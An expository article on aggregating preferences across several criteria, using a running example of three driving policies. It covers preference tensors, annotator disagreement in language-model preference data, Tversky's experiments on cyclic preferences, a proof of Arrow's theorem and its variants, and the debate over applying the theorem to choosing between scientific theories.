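# Combining Preferences over Several Criteria: Arrow's Theorem and Game-Theoretic Approaches

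## Alternatives, criteria and pairwise comparisons

Combining preferences over several criteria means turning judgments that one option is better than another in some respect into a single overall judgment. A buyer who compares laptops on price, weight and battery life does this informally. Engineers do it when they choose between designs, and so do companies that train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The problem is hard because the criteria conflict. The lightest laptop, for example, is rarely the cheapest. Much of the mathematics comes from voting theory, where voters take the place of criteria. Operations research studies the problem in a branch called multiple-criteria decision analysis, and game theory has added different kinds of tools.

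*Alternatives* are the things being compared, such as products, driving policies or written answers. A *criterion* is one respect in which alternatives can be better or worse, such as comfort or speed. In a *pairwise comparison*, someone picks the better of two alternatives. This is an *overall comparison* if the question names no criterion and the person has to judge all things considered.

A *ranking* orders all the alternatives from better to worse, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives x and y, x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as x, or both. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x ranks no lower than y, and y no lower than z, then x ranks no lower than z. A *profile* is a list of rankings of the same alternatives, one for each criterion. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns every admissible profile into one result.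 It must work for every such profile because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains for the case of voters, one looks for the procedure before knowing what the rankings will be.

### Three driving policies

Suppose a carmaker has three driving policies, that is, three programs that could steer the same car. Engineers have ranked them on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
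|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

An obvious aggregation rule is to compare the policies two at a time and count the criteria on which each is ahead. A is ahead of B on comfort and safety and behind on speed, so A beats B by two to one. By the same margin, B beats C on comfort and speed, and C beats A on speed and safety. These results form a *cycle*, so no ranking is consistent with all three. Whichever policy the carmaker picks, another is better on two of the three criteria.

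Each of the three rankings is complete and transitive, and the cycle appears only when they are combined by counting. With three voters in place of the three criteria, this is Condorcet's paradox of 1785, the starting point for Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May used the same pattern in 1954 to explain why individual people who compare options pair by pair often end up with cyclical preferences. His explanation was that they may be choosing, each time, the option that is better on more criteria.

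### Preference matrices and tensors

Real comparisons are seldom as clear-cut as the engineers' rankings. If a hundred passengers are asked whether A or B is more comfortable, some will choose B. This information is usually recorded in a *preference matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a person prefers alternative i to alternative j. In practice, this probability is estimated by the share of people who preferred i. Each person chooses either i or j, so the entries (i, j) and (j, i) sum to one. Entries comparing an alternative with itself are set to one half by convention. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, stack one such matrix for each criterion to form a *preference tensor*. The following tensor for the three policies is invented, but consistent with the rankings above.

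| Row preferred to column | Comfort: A | Comfort: B | Comfort: C | Speed: A | Speed: B | Speed: C | Safety: A | Safety: B | Safety: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Eighty per cent of people find A more comfortable than B, so the mirror entry, B over A on comfort, is 0.2. The scores for one pair across all the criteria form a *score vector*. For A against B, the scores are 0.8 on comfort, 0.1 on speed and 0.7 on safety. Because each entry determines its mirror entry, only one number per pair has to be estimated on each criterion. With d alternatives and k criteria, that makes kd(d − 1)/2 numbers, or nine for the three alternatives and three criteria here.

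Averaging the three matrices with equal weights shrinks the margins but does not remove the cycle. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.53.

The driving study by Bhatia and colleagues provides a tensor from real people. About fifty people on Amazon's crowdwork platform compared five simulated driving policies on five criteria and then overall. One policy was cautious and avoided collisions, while another kept to the left-most lane and went as fast as it could. Comparing these two, 89 per cent of people chose the fast policy on quickness. The cautious policy won on the other four criteria, with 70 per cent finding it less aggressive, 70 per cent more predictable, 68 per cent more conservative and 68 per cent less likely to collide. Overall, 70 per cent would rather have ridden with the cautious policy.

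### Disagreement between people and disagreement between criteria

Those figures show two different kinds of conflict. One is between criteria, since quickness favors one option and the other four favor the other. That conflict would remain even if every passenger gave identical answers. There is also a conflict between people, because about three in ten disagreed with the majority on predictability, and they would still disagree if predictability were the only criterion.

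An overall comparison doesn't show whether people disagree about the alternatives themselves or about how much each criterion matters. Suppose ten passengers compare A and B overall and six choose A, so the entry is 0.6. All ten might agree that A is more comfortable and B is faster, with six caring more about comfort. Or all ten might care only about comfort, with six finding A more comfortable. The overall matrix is the same in both cases, but the comfort entry in the tensor is 1 in the first and 0.6 in the second. A carmaker who wanted to please more people would offer a choice of driving styles in the first case and look again at the suspension in the second.

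Some of the ten may also not have been paying attention. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative errors, which better procedure can fix, from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience, which researchers should keep and analyse. The figure of 0.6 alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

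Most of the recent evidence on how often and why people disagree in pairwise comparisons comes from data for training and testing language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two such datasets. After setting aside cases where everyone was close to indifferent, it found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, it traced more than three quarters to matters such as length, technical depth or a prompt that people could reasonably read in two ways. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Length and technical depth can be treated as criteria, so much of the apparent disagreement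 between people is probably about what to look for and how much of it to want.

Experts also disagree when they compare alternatives. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

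Conflicts between criteria are visible only when people judge each criterion separately. The benchmark *Multi-Crit* (2025) contains separate human judgments on each criterion for answers to 425 prompts that combine text and images. For 315 of the prompts, or 74 per cent, at least two criteria favoured different answers. The benchmark was designed to test whether automated judges can handle such conflicts, so the share in everyday data may well be lower. Most datasets cannot be checked for these conflicts. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that many protocols leave the criteria unspecified, often on purpose, because the people collecting the data do not think they should tell domain experts what to value. Each expert then combines the criteria by their own unwritten rule, and the analyst averages the outcomes.

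### Why ask for comparisons, and why by criterion

Asking people for a score on each criterion seems simpler than asking for comparisons, and scores ought to contain at least as much information, because they can always be converted into comparisons but cannot be fully recovered from them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument in seven experiments with a hundred people each. Five of the tasks had a correct answer, such as judging the distance between two cities. The other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of images to a search query, did not. Each person was randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and measured how often people in each group put a pair in the wrong order or, for the tasks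 without a correct answer, how often they contradicted each other.

Direct comparison did better than scoring in all seven tasks, though by very different margins. The error fell from 46 to 17 per cent for distances between cities, but only from 31 to 29 per cent for taglines. People were also faster at comparing in every task. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Scores are also calibrated inconsistently, since one person may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same person's scores may drift over an afternoon.

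A single comparison still yields only one bit, and the same paper works out when comparisons are nonetheless the better choice. With d items, n judgments and noise of standard deviation σ in each score, the best guaranteed squared error per item is dσ²/n. The bounds for comparisons have the same form, with the noise of a comparison in place of σ and constants that worsen as the items lie further apart in quality. More judgments therefore reduce the error of both methods at the same rate, and comparisons are more accurate when their noise is low enough.

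More recent results mostly agree. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by pairwise comparison and by rating from 1 to 5, on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the experts' agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Results in machine translation are more mixed. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports higher agreement from side-by-side judging when the two best systems were compared, but for other pairings, how the methods ranked on agreement depended on the languages.

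Pairwise comparisons don't show how good any alternative is on an absolute scale. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how to evaluate computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that easily beats a very poor one. To place their rankings on a 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the ratings on which experts agreed closely. Pairwise comparisons can also require many questions. Ten alternatives make 45 pairs, so a person who compares every pair on five criteria answers 225 questions. Some pairs can be skipped, and the painting study used only half of the possible pairs.

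One reason to ask about each criterion separately is psychological. Bhatia and colleagues argue that people fall back on rules of thumb when a question is complicated, so several easy questions should produce richer and more accurate answers than one hard one. Results from *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project that trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, give this some support. Crowdworkers who gave one combined preference agreed 61.65 per cent of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. The gain is modest, and about a third of the judgments on each criterion still clashed.

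Asking about each criterion separately does not eliminate cycles either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, distinguish cycles that come from merging several criteria into one judgment from cycles that come from inconsistent judgments on a single criterion. They had a language model compare pairs of answers to 100 prompts, once using a whole checklist and once using one checklist item at a time. Cycles were less frequent when the model judged one item at a time, but many remained.

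Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a person who holds two priorities strongly may have no decisive answer to an overall comparison, and that forcing one can distort what that person reports. Asking about each criterion separately should reduce this problem. It helps less with priorities such as proportionality or equal treatment, because the right decision in one case depends on what happens in the others, so a pair considered in isolation doesn't provide enough information.

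### A ranking, a winner or a lottery

Pairwise comparisons can be used to rank all the alternatives or only to pick a winner. A consumer magazine that tests thirty washing machines wants a full ranking, while the carmaker needs only one policy to install. Sometimes a winner exists where a ranking does not. Suppose we add a policy D to the example, and it comes first on comfort and speed. D then beats each of A, B and C on at least two of the three criteria, so the carmaker can install it even though A, B and C still form a cycle. *Back to Blackwell* therefore counts prompts with a cycle separately from prompts where no answer beats all the others, because a cycle among weak answers does not matter to someone who wants only the best one.

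Without D there is no such winner. The carmaker could then settle for a *lottery*, a probability distribution over the alternatives. In the driving study, a randomized policy drew one of the five basic policies every 18 time steps and followed it until the next draw. Choosing a single winner is the special case in which one alternative has probability one. For any preference matrix, even one with a cycle, there is a lottery that no alternative beats more than half the time. There is no such guarantee for a full ranking, the output that Arrow's theorem is about.

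## Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A person who compares options by counting the criteria that favor each can end up with cyclic preferences, as the carmaker did. Utility theory cannot represent a cycle, because it describes a person's preferences by giving every option a number, and if x has a higher number than y and y has a higher number than z, then x has a higher number than z. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1954) argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately, because people who judge by numerous criteria can be expected to have cyclic preferences.

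### Cycles in one person's choices

May's evidence included an experiment with 62 college students. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that he asked the students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, presented two at a time, with no ties allowed.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
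| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The pattern is the same as for the three driving policies, with intelligence replacing comfort, looks replacing speed and wealth replacing safety. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, and all of them chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as they would have if they had chosen the option that was better on more criteria.

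The number of cycles is weak evidence by itself. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so 62 students flipping coins would have produced about fifteen or sixteen cycles. But coin flips would have produced cycles in both directions about equally often. The chance that seventeen random cycles would all run in the direction May predicted is 1 in 131,072.

The other 45 students made consistent choices, and 21 of them ranked the partners from most to least intelligent. So letting one criterion decide was slightly more common than counting. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi gets the same cycle by comparing three universities on research, teaching and external impact. Nurmi thinks counting is natural when the criteria are roughly equal in importance, but many of May's students evidently didn't think they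 were.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a single cycle may also be a slip. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) therefore asked the same people the same questions repeatedly, and counted a person as preferring x to y only if they chose x more than half the time. He listed May's study among several that had found no significant cycles by this standard, and set out to construct alternatives that would produce them.

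Tversky started from a rule that an employer might well follow. The employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. In Bar-Hillel and Margalit's example, three applicants have IQs of 115, 117 and 120 and seven, three and zero years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but the third to the first because of intelligence. Tversky called such a rule a *lexicographic semiorder*.

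Tversky's first experiment used five gambles. The chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better chance when they were far apart. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a screening session. Eight showed signs of this pattern and returned once a week for five weeks, choosing between each pair twenty times in all.

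Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and for five the violation was statistically significant. One participant took the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the largest prize over the one with the best chance of winning only 15 per cent of the time. Of another 36 students Tversky screened, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original gambles and only 6 when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning.

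In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The fifteen students who passed the screening each judged five new applicants, whose scores were spaced to suit the threshold the student had seemed to use. Cycles appeared in 30.7 per cent of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 19.9 per cent Tversky expected from transitive preferences with some inconsistency. None of the students realized that their preferences were cyclic.

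These experiments looked for cycles in people selected as likely to have them, and researchers still disagree about how common cycles are. Later experimenters gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and found very few who repeated a cyclic pattern. But a reanalysis of six replications found many people whose choices violated transitivity by Tversky's standard. In a more recent experiment, closer to May's, on potential romantic partners, models with transitive preferences explained the choices better than models that allowed cycles.

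Part of the disagreement is about the standard itself. Suppose a person's ranking of three options depends on their mood, and is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB on each occasion. They will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox with moods in place of voters, and by Tversky's standard the person has a cyclic preference, though their ranking is transitive at every moment.

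Tversky also proved a theorem about when it is safe to compare options one criterion at a time. Let u₁(x) be the value that a person places on x with respect to criterion 1, and so on up to criterion k. The person takes the difference between x and y on each criterion, uses a function φ to turn it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. They prefer x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₖ(uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)) > 0.

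Each φ is continuous and increasing, and a lead for x counts as much as an equal lead for y counts in the opposite direction. With three or more criteria, such preferences are transitive if and only if every φ is linear, so that twice the difference always counts twice as much. The person would then reach the same preferences by giving each option a total score and comparing the totals. With two criteria, the functions can be curved, but they must be the same function up to a change of unit.

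Counting the criteria on which an option leads is an extreme departure from linearity, since a lead of any size adds exactly one. The employer's three-point threshold is another. Tversky's theorem applies only to rules that add up differences, while Arrow's applies to every rule that uses only rankings.

### Arrow's conditions for criteria

Arrow had voters in mind, but his proof also works when the rankings come from criteria. The conditions below are the standard ones from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with criteria in place of individuals. "Strictly ahead" means ranked higher, not tied. For each condition, the last column gives a rule for the driving policies that breaks that condition and meets the other four, so none of the five follows from the rest.

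| Condition | Requirement | Rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible list of rankings, one for each criterion. | Count criteria, but give no result if the count does not produce a ranking. |
| Ordering | The result is always a ranking, complete and transitive, with ties allowed. | Count criteria in every case. |
| Weak Pareto | If x is strictly ahead of y on every criterion, x is strictly ahead of y in the result. | Always rank A first, B second and C third. |
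| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every criterion orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the two results also order x and y the same way. | Give two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, and rank by total points. |
| No dictator criterion | There is no criterion such that, for every pair and in every profile, being strictly ahead on that criterion means being strictly ahead in the result. | Rank by safety, and use comfort only to separate equally safe policies. |

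Three policies can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three criteria give 13³ = 2,197 profiles, including the engineers' table. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to work for all of them, but a carmaker who already knows that some profiles cannot occur has no reason to require this.

The engineers' table shows that counting fails the ordering condition. One practical reason to want an ordering, which the economist Charles Plott worked out in 1973, is that the choice should not depend on the sequence of comparisons. Suppose the carmaker first compares A with B and B with C, and then compares the winners. A and B win the first round, and A then beats B. If the carmaker starts with A against C and B against C instead, C and B win the first round, and B then beats C, so whoever sets the sequence can decide which policy goes into the car.

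The points rule violates independence. On the engineers' table, all three policies tie with three points each. Suppose a new measurement shows that C is faster than B, which changes the speed ranking from B, C, A to C, B, A. C then has four points, A still has three, and B has two. C is now ahead of A, although every criterion ranks those two as it did before. Independence compares two profiles of the same alternatives, so it does not directly concern what happens when someone withdraws an alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow caused some of the confusion on this point by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close.

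A dictator criterion can leave some comparisons to other criteria. Under the safety-first rule, for example, comfort separates policies that are equally safe. A criterion can also be a dictator without anyone having decided to give it special weight. If speed were always the exact reverse of safety, the two would cancel out in every count, and the result would always be the comfort ranking. Comfort would then meet the definition of a dictator criterion on those profiles, even though the rule treats all three criteria alike. Such cancellation cannot explain a dictator criterion on an unrestricted domain, because the domain includes profiles where every other criterion points the other way, and the dictator criterion prevails in those too.

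By Arrow's theorem, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and finitely many criteria. In that case, every rule that meets the first four has a dictator criterion. With only two alternatives and at least two criteria, a rule that ranks each alternative by the number of criteria favoring it meets all five.

### Proof by decisive sets

The proof applies to any rule that meets the first four conditions. A set S of criteria is *decisive for x over y* if x is strictly ahead of y in the rule's result whenever x is strictly ahead of y on every criterion in S, whatever the rankings on the other criteria. The set is *decisive* if this is true for every pair of alternatives. By weak Pareto, the set of all criteria is decisive. If a decisive set has only one member, that member is a dictator criterion. The proof starts from the full set and discards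 criteria until one is left.

It also needs a weaker notion. S is *weakly decisive for x over y* if x is strictly ahead in the result whenever x is strictly ahead on every criterion in S and y is strictly ahead on every criterion outside S. One such profile in which x is strictly ahead in the result is enough to establish weak decisiveness, because all such profiles order x and y the same way on each criterion and so, by independence, give the same result for x and y.

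#### Decisiveness spreads to every pair

Suppose S is weakly decisive for x over y. Let z be a third alternative. The theorem needs at least three alternatives because of this step. We want to show that S is decisive for x over z.

Take any profile in which x is strictly ahead of z on every criterion in S, and make a second profile from it by moving only y. On the criteria in S, place y between x and z. On all the others, place y above both. By unrestricted domain, the rule gives a result for this new profile. In that result:

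1. x is strictly ahead of y, because S is weakly decisive for x over y.
2. y is strictly ahead of z by weak Pareto, because y is now ahead of z on every criterion.
3. x is therefore strictly ahead of z, by transitivity.

Moving y did not change how any criterion orders x and z, so by independence x is also strictly ahead of z in the result for the original profile.

A similar argument shows that S is decisive for z over y. Take a profile in which z is strictly ahead of y on every criterion in S, and move only x, placing it between z and y on the criteria in S and below both on the others. Then, in the overall ranking, z is ahead of x by weak Pareto and x is ahead of y because S is weakly decisive, so z is ahead of y.

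We can therefore replace either member of the pair with a third alternative. Repeating this reaches every pair in both directions, so S is decisive for all pairs. For example, x over y leads to x over z, then y over z, then y over x.

Under the first four conditions, the carmaker therefore cannot let comfort settle A against B and speed settle B against C. If comfort can prevail against the other criteria on one pair, it prevails on every pair.

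#### A decisive set can be made smaller

Now suppose S is decisive and contains at least two criteria. Split it into two nonempty parts, S₁ and S₂. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to give a result for the following profile, with any further alternatives placed at the bottom of each ranking.

| Criteria | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in S₁ | A | B | C |
| Those in S₂ | C | A | B |
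| All others | B | C | A |

A is ahead of B on every criterion in S, and S is decisive, so A is strictly ahead of B in the result. Because the result is complete, either A is strictly ahead of C or C is at least level with A.

If A is strictly ahead of C in the overall ranking, that order matches the criteria in S₁ and is the reverse of the order on all the others, where C is ahead of A. S₁ is then weakly decisive for A over C, and therefore decisive for every pair.

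If C ranks at least as high as A overall, then by transitivity C ranks strictly above B, because A ranks strictly above B. Only the criteria in S₂ place C above B, so S₂ is weakly decisive for C over B and therefore decisive for every pair.

In both cases we have a smaller decisive set. We can keep splitting it in the same way until one criterion is left, and that criterion is a dictator. The number of criteria has to be finite because otherwise the splitting might never end.

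This profile is the engineers' table if S₁ is comfort, S₂ is safety and speed is the only other criterion. Suppose the carmaker's rule follows comfort and safety whenever they agree, so that A is ahead of B. If the rule puts C below A, it follows comfort against speed and safety. If it puts C level with A or above it, then C is above B, and the rule follows safety against comfort and speed. The rule can therefore produce a ranking only by following one criterion against the other two, and by the spreading argument it must then follow that criterion in every comparison.

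### Weaker demands on the result

The proof needs full transitivity at only one point, where C may be tied with A. If C is tied with A and A is strictly ahead of B, the ordering condition puts C strictly ahead of B. One could reasonably drop this requirement, because a passenger may feel no difference in comfort between C and A, or between C and B, and still feel that A is more comfortable than B. Plott showed that transitivity of strict preference alone is still enough to stop the schedule of comparisons from affecting the choice.

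Amartya Sen found a rule that meets this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions, but he noted that people would not generally find it attractive. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every such rule is what he called a liberum veto oligarchy. Here the oligarchy is a group of criteria, or a single criterion if there is a dictator. If x is strictly ahead of y on every criterion in the group, x is strictly ahead in the result. If x is strictly ahead of y on even one of them, y cannot be strictly ahead in the result.

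Gibbard's result can be proved with the same tools, because the spreading argument used only the transitivity of strict preference. Suppose S and T are both decisive. Take a profile in which A is ahead of B on exactly the criteria in S, B is ahead of C on exactly those in T, and A is ahead of C on exactly those in both, with C ahead of A on all the others. In the combined preference, A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, so A is ahead of C. S and T must share at least one criterion, because otherwise C would be ahead of A on every criterion and weak Pareto would put C ahead of A. The shared criteria therefore form a decisive set. It follows that there is a smallest decisive set, contained in all the others, and this set is the oligarchy.

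It remains to show that each member of the oligarchy has a veto. Suppose x is ahead of y on a member criterion i, but y is strictly ahead of x in the result. Place a third alternative z between x and y on i and above both on every other criterion. In the result, z is then ahead of y by weak Pareto and y is still ahead of x by independence, so z is ahead of x. But x is ahead of z on i, and z is ahead of x on all the other criteria, so those other criteria form a decisive set. This is impossible, because i belongs to every decisive set.

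Suppose comfort and safety form the oligarchy for the driving policies. On the engineers' table, A is strictly ahead of B because it is better on both. C is tied with A and with B because comfort and safety disagree about both pairs. The carmaker can eliminate B but cannot choose between A and C, and speed has no influence. If speed joins the oligarchy, no criterion is left out, but all three policies tie. A larger oligarchy avoids favoring a few criteria, but it settles fewer comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that relaxing transitivity in this way is not a promising route around Arrow's theorem.

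A still weaker demand is that strict preferences never form a cycle. A may then be ahead of B and B ahead of C while A and C are tied. With finitely many alternatives, the absence of cycles guarantees that at least one is unbeaten. This demand also permits rules that are not oligarchies. A natural idea is to require more than a simple majority of the criteria.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that a cycle can arise even if one option is ranked above another only when it is better on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, a rule that seems obviously right. Suppose there are twelve options, ranked from 1 to 12 on the first criterion. The ranking on each further criterion is the previous ranking with its top option moved to the end. Option 1 is then ahead of option 2 on eleven criteria, option 2 is ahead of option 3 on eleven, and so on, until option 12 is ahead of option 1 on eleven.

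The same construction proves a more general result. Suppose there are at least as many alternatives as criteria, and a rule satisfies unrestricted domain and independence and never produces a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose also that the rule treats all pairs of alternatives alike, and that moving an alternative up on some criterion never harms it in the result. Then at least one criterion has a veto.

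To see why, suppose that no criterion has a veto. Then for each criterion, some y can come out strictly ahead of some x despite being behind on that criterion. If we move y ahead of x on all the other criteria, y must still come out ahead. Because the rule treats all pairs alike, any alternative that is ahead of another on all criteria but one comes out ahead of it, whichever criterion is the exception. The shifted rankings then produce a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the rule produces none.

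The requirement on the number of alternatives matters. With twelve criteria and only three policies, the carmaker could count one policy as better if it is ahead on at least nine criteria, and accept a tie otherwise. No criterion would have a veto. There could be no cycle either, because each of its three steps would fail on at most three criteria, so at least three criteria would have to rank the policies in a cycle, which no ranking can do. With three criteria and three policies, this approach no longer works, and any rule that meets the conditions must give some criterion a veto.

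### Profiles without cycles and inputs beyond rankings

Arrow's theorem implies that any rule that meets the other conditions and has no dictator criterion fails to produce a ranking for at least one profile, though not necessarily for every profile. Leaving out ties, three policies can be ranked in six ways, so three criteria give 216 profiles. Counting criteria produces a cycle in only 12 of these, or about 5.6 per cent, and a ranking in the other 204. The 12 are the engineers' table, the same table with the direction of the cycle reversed, and the versions of both with the rankings assigned to different criteria.

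That percentage would be the risk of a cycle only if all the profiles were equally likely, and real criteria tend to be related. If the speed ranking is always the reverse of the safety ranking, for example, the risk is zero. A carmaker who has already measured the policies can check whether there is a cycle. The theorem matters most to someone who has to commit to a rule in advance or who will apply the same rule to many sets of rankings.

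The theorem also covers only rules that take just rankings as input. If A is slightly more comfortable than B but much slower, the rankings show that each car is better on one criterion, but not by how much. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Whether gaps in comfort and speed can be put on a common scale is a separate question. If they can, the carmaker can add up the scores and always get a ranking, as in the linear case of Tversky's theorem. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the scores contain information that his conditions exclude. However, more detailed data alone do not guarantee a ranking, since averaging the matrices of the invented preference tensor still left a cycle.

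## Whether Arrow's conditions are reasonable for criteria

Arrow's theorem matters to the carmaker only if there is good reason to accept its conditions. Arrow called them value judgments and defended them for people, who can change their minds and have a claim to fair treatment. Neither is obviously true of comfort, speed or safety, so each condition needs a separate defence when criteria replace voters.

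### Whether a criterion could rank the alternatives differently

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings. This makes sense in an election, because each voter might have had other preferences. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that the requirement makes no sense for moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of her argument was that a moral criterion can rank any given alternatives in only one way. A person may come to prefer a kind lie to a painful truth, but the lie will never be the more honest of the two. A method for weighing moral reasons therefore doesn't need to handle combinations in which the lie ranks higher on honesty.

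Some of the carmaker's criteria are like this. If policy B is faster than policy A because B's program sets a higher speed limit, a version of B with a lower limit would be a different policy. Comfort is less fixed, since it also depends on the roads and the passengers.

However, Arrow's reason for the condition was that people may have to adopt a rule before they know the rankings. An engineer who has not yet worked out which policy is faster needs a rule that works for either answer, even if only one was ever possible. Measurement error is another reason to consider several profiles, because the engineer has to apply the rule to rankings other than the recorded ones to find out how much an error would matter. But these reasons only justify including profiles that, for all the engineer knows, might be correct.

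### Choosing between scientific theories

The most detailed debate about the domain condition concerns scientific theories. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought there were many acceptable ways of weighing these criteria and no neutral way to choose between them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, used Arrow's theorem to argue for a more worrying possibility, that there is no acceptable way at all. The argument has four premises:

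1. Scientists often choose between three or more theories. For example, two variables may be correlated because the first causes the second, because the second causes the first, or because something else causes both.
2. Each criterion ranks the theories, and scientists have only these rankings to go on.
3. An acceptable rule must produce an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
4. The rule must also satisfy weak Pareto and independence, and have no dictator criterion.

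Okasha himself rejected the second premise in some cases, because scientists can sometimes measure fit and simplicity on scales that contain more information than a ranking. In a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga accepted that the theorem applies but doubted that such scales are often available. In *Rational theory choice*, Bradley (2013) argued that scientific rationality requires less than Okasha had assumed.

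In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) rejected the third premise. He built a small model with seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. A theory's simplicity depends only on what it claims, so the ranking by simplicity never changes. The ranking by fit changes with the data, but one version of the model has only 511 possible sets of data and therefore at most 511 profiles. An unrestricted domain would have more than 2.2 billion profiles. Some rankings by fit are also impossible. A straight line is a parabola with one coefficient set to zero, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line.

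In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) conceded that unrestricted domain is too strong when a criterion is rigid in this way, but noted that some criteria are not. Bayesians, for example, compare theories by how probable they were before the evidence came in and by how probable they make the evidence, and either ranking could have been different. His main objection was that many smaller domains also rule out every acceptable rule, so showing that the domain is restricted does not show that an acceptable rule exists.

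Okasha knew of only a partial answer, from the economist John Weymark, for the case of one rigid criterion and one free criterion. If neither criterion produces ties, some rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions. But among any three theories, there is at least one pair on which a single criterion always prevails.

The driving policies illustrate both parts of this result. Suppose speed and comfort are the only criteria, the speed ranking is always B, C, A, and the comfort ranking can be any order without ties. The rule that puts A last and ranks B and C by comfort always gives a ranking, and it satisfies weak Pareto and independence. Speed is not a dictator because comfort determines the order of B and C, and comfort is not a dictator because A stays last even when the comfort ranking puts it higher.

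Now suppose instead that every disagreement between speed and comfort produces a tie. If the comfort ranking is A, B, C and the speed ranking is B, C, A, then A ties with both B and C, so by transitivity B ties with C. This contradicts weak Pareto, because B is ahead of C on both criteria.

The same kind of rule works for more alternatives and criteria. If one criterion has a fixed ranking without ties and the others vary freely, the rule can keep that ranking except for the order of its top two alternatives, which a majority of the criteria decides. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, but it is a bad rule because the fixed criterion settles almost every comparison. Morreau was right that Arrow's theorem does not apply here, but this does not guarantee that an acceptable rule exists.

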